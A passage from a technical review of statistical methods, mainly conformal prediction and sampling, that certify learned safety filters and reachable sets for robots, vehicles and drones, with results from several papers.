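Tolerating a few failures can preserve much of the set. In the original method, one failed state with a high learned value determines the threshold, and a larger sample is more likely to contain such an outlier. More simulation therefore tends to give a smaller set with a stronger guarantee. In the three-car problem, the original method kept 0.56 of the whole region's volume at a safety level of 99.999 per cent. Accepting some failures increased the volume to 0.81 but lowered the safety level to 99.974 per cent, which raised the permitted share of failures from one state in 100,000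 to about one in 3,800.

Lin and Bansal derive the same limit from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses a model's errors on held-out data to set a margin for new data. For a chosen miss rate α, the method sets the margin so that about a fraction 1 − α of the held-out errors fall within it. A new error from the same distribution then falls within the margin with probability at least 1 − α. In their derivation, each simulated trajectory's score is the negative of its smallest safety margin, so a failure has a score of zero or more.

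In this version, a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1 describes the share of the set from which the policy succeeds. This share exceeds the 1 − ε given by the formula above with probability exactly 1 − β. For example, 731 failures among 3,684,118 samples support a safe share of at least 99.979 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. More generally, when scenario optimisation discards the largest scores, the largest remaining score is the margin that conformal prediction would choose.

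Conformal prediction results are often given as the mean of the Beta distribution, (N − k)/(N + 1), which is a more favourable figure than the lower limit. For 50 successes in 50 trials, the mean is 50/51, or 98.0 per cent, and the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence is 94.2 per cent.

### One badly learned region can shrink the whole set

A single threshold applies to all states, so an error in one place removes states elsewhere. One critic in the running example is correct for states below 0.5 and gives 0.1 to all others. If we sample states between −2 and 1 and run u = −1 against d = 0.5, about one run in six fails, and every failed state has a learned value of 0.1. The threshold therefore rises to 0.1, and the second round has no failures.

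The remaining states are the same 80 per cent of the true set that the solver's error bound certified in the previous section. The critic was exactly right at all the true safe states that the correction removed. The correction had to remove them because their correct values were no higher than the critic's false value beyond 0.5.

Lin and Bansal deliberately produced the same effect by training the car's network for 8,000 epochs instead of 100,000. Most failures occurred near one heading, but the threshold rose to 0.37, which enlarged the unsafe region at every heading, including those where the network was almost accurate. The value in this problem measures clearance from the obstacle, so the corrected set requires a learned clearance larger than the obstacle's 0.25-metre radius.

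Using separate thresholds for separate regions reduces the volume lost when the set is shrunk. Lin and Bansal trained a second network on a million simulated outcomes to predict how badly the policy would do from each state. They sorted the states into ten groups by this prediction and corrected each group separately, which increased the recovered volume by 35 per cent. The second network does not have to be accurate, because each group still has to pass its own random test.

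The 2023 paper also retrains the value network on simulated outcomes, while keeping the policy fixed. The loss compares the network's output with the margin the policy achieved, and gives errors on the cautious side only a thousandth of the weight. Unlike the critic loss, this loss measures the value error directly. At a safety level of 99.99 per cent, retraining increased the recovered volume from 0.782 to 0.800 for the three cars and from 0.334 to 0.366 for a rocket landing. When the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, the original network yielded no safe set at that level, while the retrained one yielded a set with a volume of 0.19.

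Better training before the test can help just as much. DeepReach normally minimises two losses at once, one for violations of the differential equation and one for errors at the end of the time horizon T, where the correct value is simply the known margin l(x). Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, remove the second loss by writing the value function as

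V_θ(x, t) = l(x) + (T − t) · O_θ(x, t)

where O_θ is the network's output. At t = T the second term is zero whatever the network does, so the end values are always correct. They call the method ExactBC and measured the volume that remained after Lin and Bansal's correction at a 99.99 per cent safety level. The results are averages over five training runs, as a percentage of the whole region:

| Task | State variables | DeepReach | ExactBC |
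|---|---|---|---|
| Rimless wheel reaching a steady gait | 2 | 44.1% | 51.4% |
| Bicycle robot among five obstacles | 5 | 41.4% | 61.1% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.4% | 33.4% |
| Three aircraft avoiding each other | 9 | 62.3% | 68.6% |

The size of a learned set is a poor guide to the errors that determine its threshold. Before the correction, the two bicycle networks' learned sets had 92 and 95 per cent of the volume of a reference solution on a coarse grid. After it, they kept 41 and 61 per cent of the region. Singh and colleagues suggest that the narrow gaps between obstacles require a larger correction.

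The baseline's 0.4 per cent in the most dramatic row may be partly due to its training settings. Lin and Bansal had recovered a volume of 0.334 with ordinary DeepReach on a rocket task with the same equations of motion, landing zone and safety level. For the three aircraft, the difference between the methods is smaller than the standard deviation of DeepReach's results across the five runs (7.2 percentage points).

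### A share of states, against the simulated disturbances

A limit on the share of failing states does not show whether any particular state fails. With twelve variables, a box that spans 68 per cent of each variable's range has about 1 per cent of the total volume, so a policy could fail at every state in the box and still meet the limit "at most 1 per cent of states fail".

The share also depends on how the engineers sampled the states, usually uniformly. Drones in a race all pass through the same gate, so they may spend much of their time in the small part of the set where the policy fails. Sampling from the starting states of real missions is more useful. A 1 per cent limit then means at most one failed mission in a hundred on average, provided that later missions start from the same distribution.

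A poor actor does not invalidate this statement when there is no disturbance, because the share of unsafe states cannot exceed the share of failures. None of Lin and Bansal's experiments included a disturbance, and both of their papers leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

The test result covers only the disturbances that were simulated. In the running example, all 688 runs succeed when the critic for d = 0 is tested with d = 0, but d = 0.5 makes the same controller fail from one sixth of the learned set. More samples would only increase confidence in the result for d = 0, which is the wrong disturbance. Testing against a weak learned adversary has the same problem.

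The certificates of Li and colleagues cover every state in a ball and every allowed disturbance, but covering a large region takes too many balls. Engineers can combine these certificates with sampling, because the sampling formula works with any pass-or-fail test. Suppose they draw 688 states from the learned set and apply the Lipschitz or cone test to each instead of simulating one disturbance. If all pass, at most 1 per cent of the set would fail that test, at 99.9 per cent confidence, and each state that passes is safe against every allowed disturbance. However, these tests also reject many safe states, so the threshold would usually have to rise further.

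### When the dynamics are learned too

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine random starting states with a check of this kind for systems whose rule f nobody knows. Their method, ReCORS, trains a network to predict the next state and tests a policy in three stages:

1. It runs the policy in the environment and compares each real trajectory with the network's prediction. Conformal prediction turns the differences into a margin for each time step, chosen so that the real trajectory stays within the margins at all K steps with probability at least 1 − α.
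2. It draws N new starting states, predicts a trajectory from each, and surrounds the prediction with the margins. A starting state passes if this tube contains no unsafe state.
3. It calculates a lower bound on the probability that the real system stays safe for K steps from a random start.

If v is the share of starting states that pass, the bound is

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

The square root allows for the random choice of starting states, and δ is the chance that this allowance is too small. Ma and colleagues used α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is then

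(1 − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83

So the strongest guarantee these settings can give is that about 83 per cent of trajectories are safe. Lin and Bansal reached 99.99 per cent, but they used an exact simulator and far more runs.

Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other reinforcement learning methods in seven simulated environments, including a cart that balances a pole, lane following and drones. On the cart, none of the other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, whereas ReCORS still had a high bound at 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. In the drone tasks, two other methods, including that of Ganai, Gong and colleagues, matched its guarantees over long horizons, but they did so by hovering almost in place and earned little reward. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, two methods earned more reward than ReCORS but had weaker guarantees. The comparison somewhat favours ReCORS, because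 it trains its policy and prediction network to pass this test.

The learned model is probably more valuable for training than for the final bound. The method already needs 1,000 real trajectories to set the margins. If all of them were safe, the binomial formula would give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the share of unsafe trajectories at 95 per cent confidence, without any model. But the training algorithm can use the tubes to work out how to make the policy safer, which it cannot do with a count of failures.

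The theorem assumes that the margins hold with probability 1 − α from every starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. With the weaker guarantee, one would have to subtract α from the share of states that pass instead of multiplying that share by 1 − α. The difference is small when almost all states pass, but if only half do, the bound falls from about 0.45 to 0.40, before the allowances for sampling. Ma and colleagues also assume that the controller observes the full state perfectly, and they name this limitation as the most important open problem. Their environments can be random, but the bound covers only the randomness that occurs in the data, not a worst-case opponent.

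### When the threshold changes the states that the system visits

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, apply conformal prediction to critics from actor-critic training. They used DDPG to train five critics and their fallback policies on Li and colleagues' highway task without a disturbance, with a different random seed for each critic. For every critic, they took 10,000 states, simulated the fallback policy from each state, and recorded how far the critic's value exceeded the value the fallback achieved. The safety margin is the overestimate that only 6 per cent of states exceed. The filter subtracts this margin from the critic's value and switches to the fallback if the result is zero or negative.

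| Critic | Safety margin | Runs with a violation, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 11 |

Without a filter, 23 of 50 runs had a violation, so all five filters helped. But among the five, the filters with the largest margins, which intervene earliest, had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the states the fallback has to handle. In training, the fallback took over only when danger was close. With a large margin, it takes over far from the other cars, in situations that were rare in training, and may behave unpredictably.

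A simpler explanation fits the table equally well. A large margin means that the critic greatly overestimated what its fallback could achieve, and such a fallback may be bad at avoiding crashes. Raising the threshold gives the fallback more time, which helps only if the fallback can use it.

In either case, data from the old threshold cannot guarantee how the system behaves with the new one. Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage. They run the complete filtered system from new random starts and apply the Beta distribution to the results. This restores a valid statement about whole trajectories, but with 50 runs it is a weak one. The best critic had one violation, which supports only a violation rate of "at most about 9 per cent" at 95 per cent confidence. They also tried combining all five critics in a filter that intervenes only when all five predict danger. The better of two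 versions had two violations in 50 runs, one more than the best single critic.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) instead adjusts the threshold while the system is running, based on the difference between the learned value at the current state and an updated value after the next observation. This limits the average rate, over time, of actions that the learned value function classifies as unsafe. The difference closely resembles a Bellman error and probably has the same weakness, since a critic can be consistent from one step to the next and still be wrong.

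### Filters that work from images

Some robots have no list of positions and speeds to give a critic, so a world model compresses their camera images into a list of numbers called a *latent*. A latent safety filter learns its value function from the latent. According to *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a classifier trained on labelled images supplies the failure margin, and actor-critic reinforcement learning typically supplies the value function when the latent has 512 or more numbers.

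Statistical tests are harder here because they require knowing which latents are truly unsafe. *AnySafe* (2025), a filter that lets the user specify a danger with an image, calibrates how similar two images must be to count as the same danger. It then applies that threshold to the value function, assuming that the value function's own errors are marginal. Calibrating the value function directly would require labels for the true unsafe set. The calibration therefore does not detect a critic that learned the wrong boundary.

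Even with correct labels, a filter can meet an overall limit on errors and still fail seriously. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests three filters on a simulated ball steered through a maze with a block at a random position. The block appears only in the camera image, not in the position and speed inputs. For each filter, a classifier rates every proposed action, and conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the filter accepts at most about 2 per cent of hazardous actions. When a filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

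| Source of the latent | Hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels as well | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate network trained on safety labels only | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters meet the overall limit to within sampling error. The first accepts 15.3 per cent of the hazards that exist only because of the block, more than seven times the limit, because its latent contains almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes in which only the block's position differed, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The first filter classified the action the same way in both scenes of every pair, while the third distinguished between the scenes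 in 86 per cent of pairs.

Raising the caution threshold cannot recover information that the latent lacks. It makes the filter reject both safe and hazardous actions, which is why the first two filters often stopped the ball before it reached its goal. With the third filter, which used a slightly different classifier for these runs, the ball reached as many goals as without a filter, and collisions with the block fell from 11 to 1 per cent of episodes. However, the ball hit a wall in 6 per cent of episodes, more often than with the other two filters. The 2 per cent limit does not cover these runs, because the calibration data came from random actions, whereas a planner chose the actions here.
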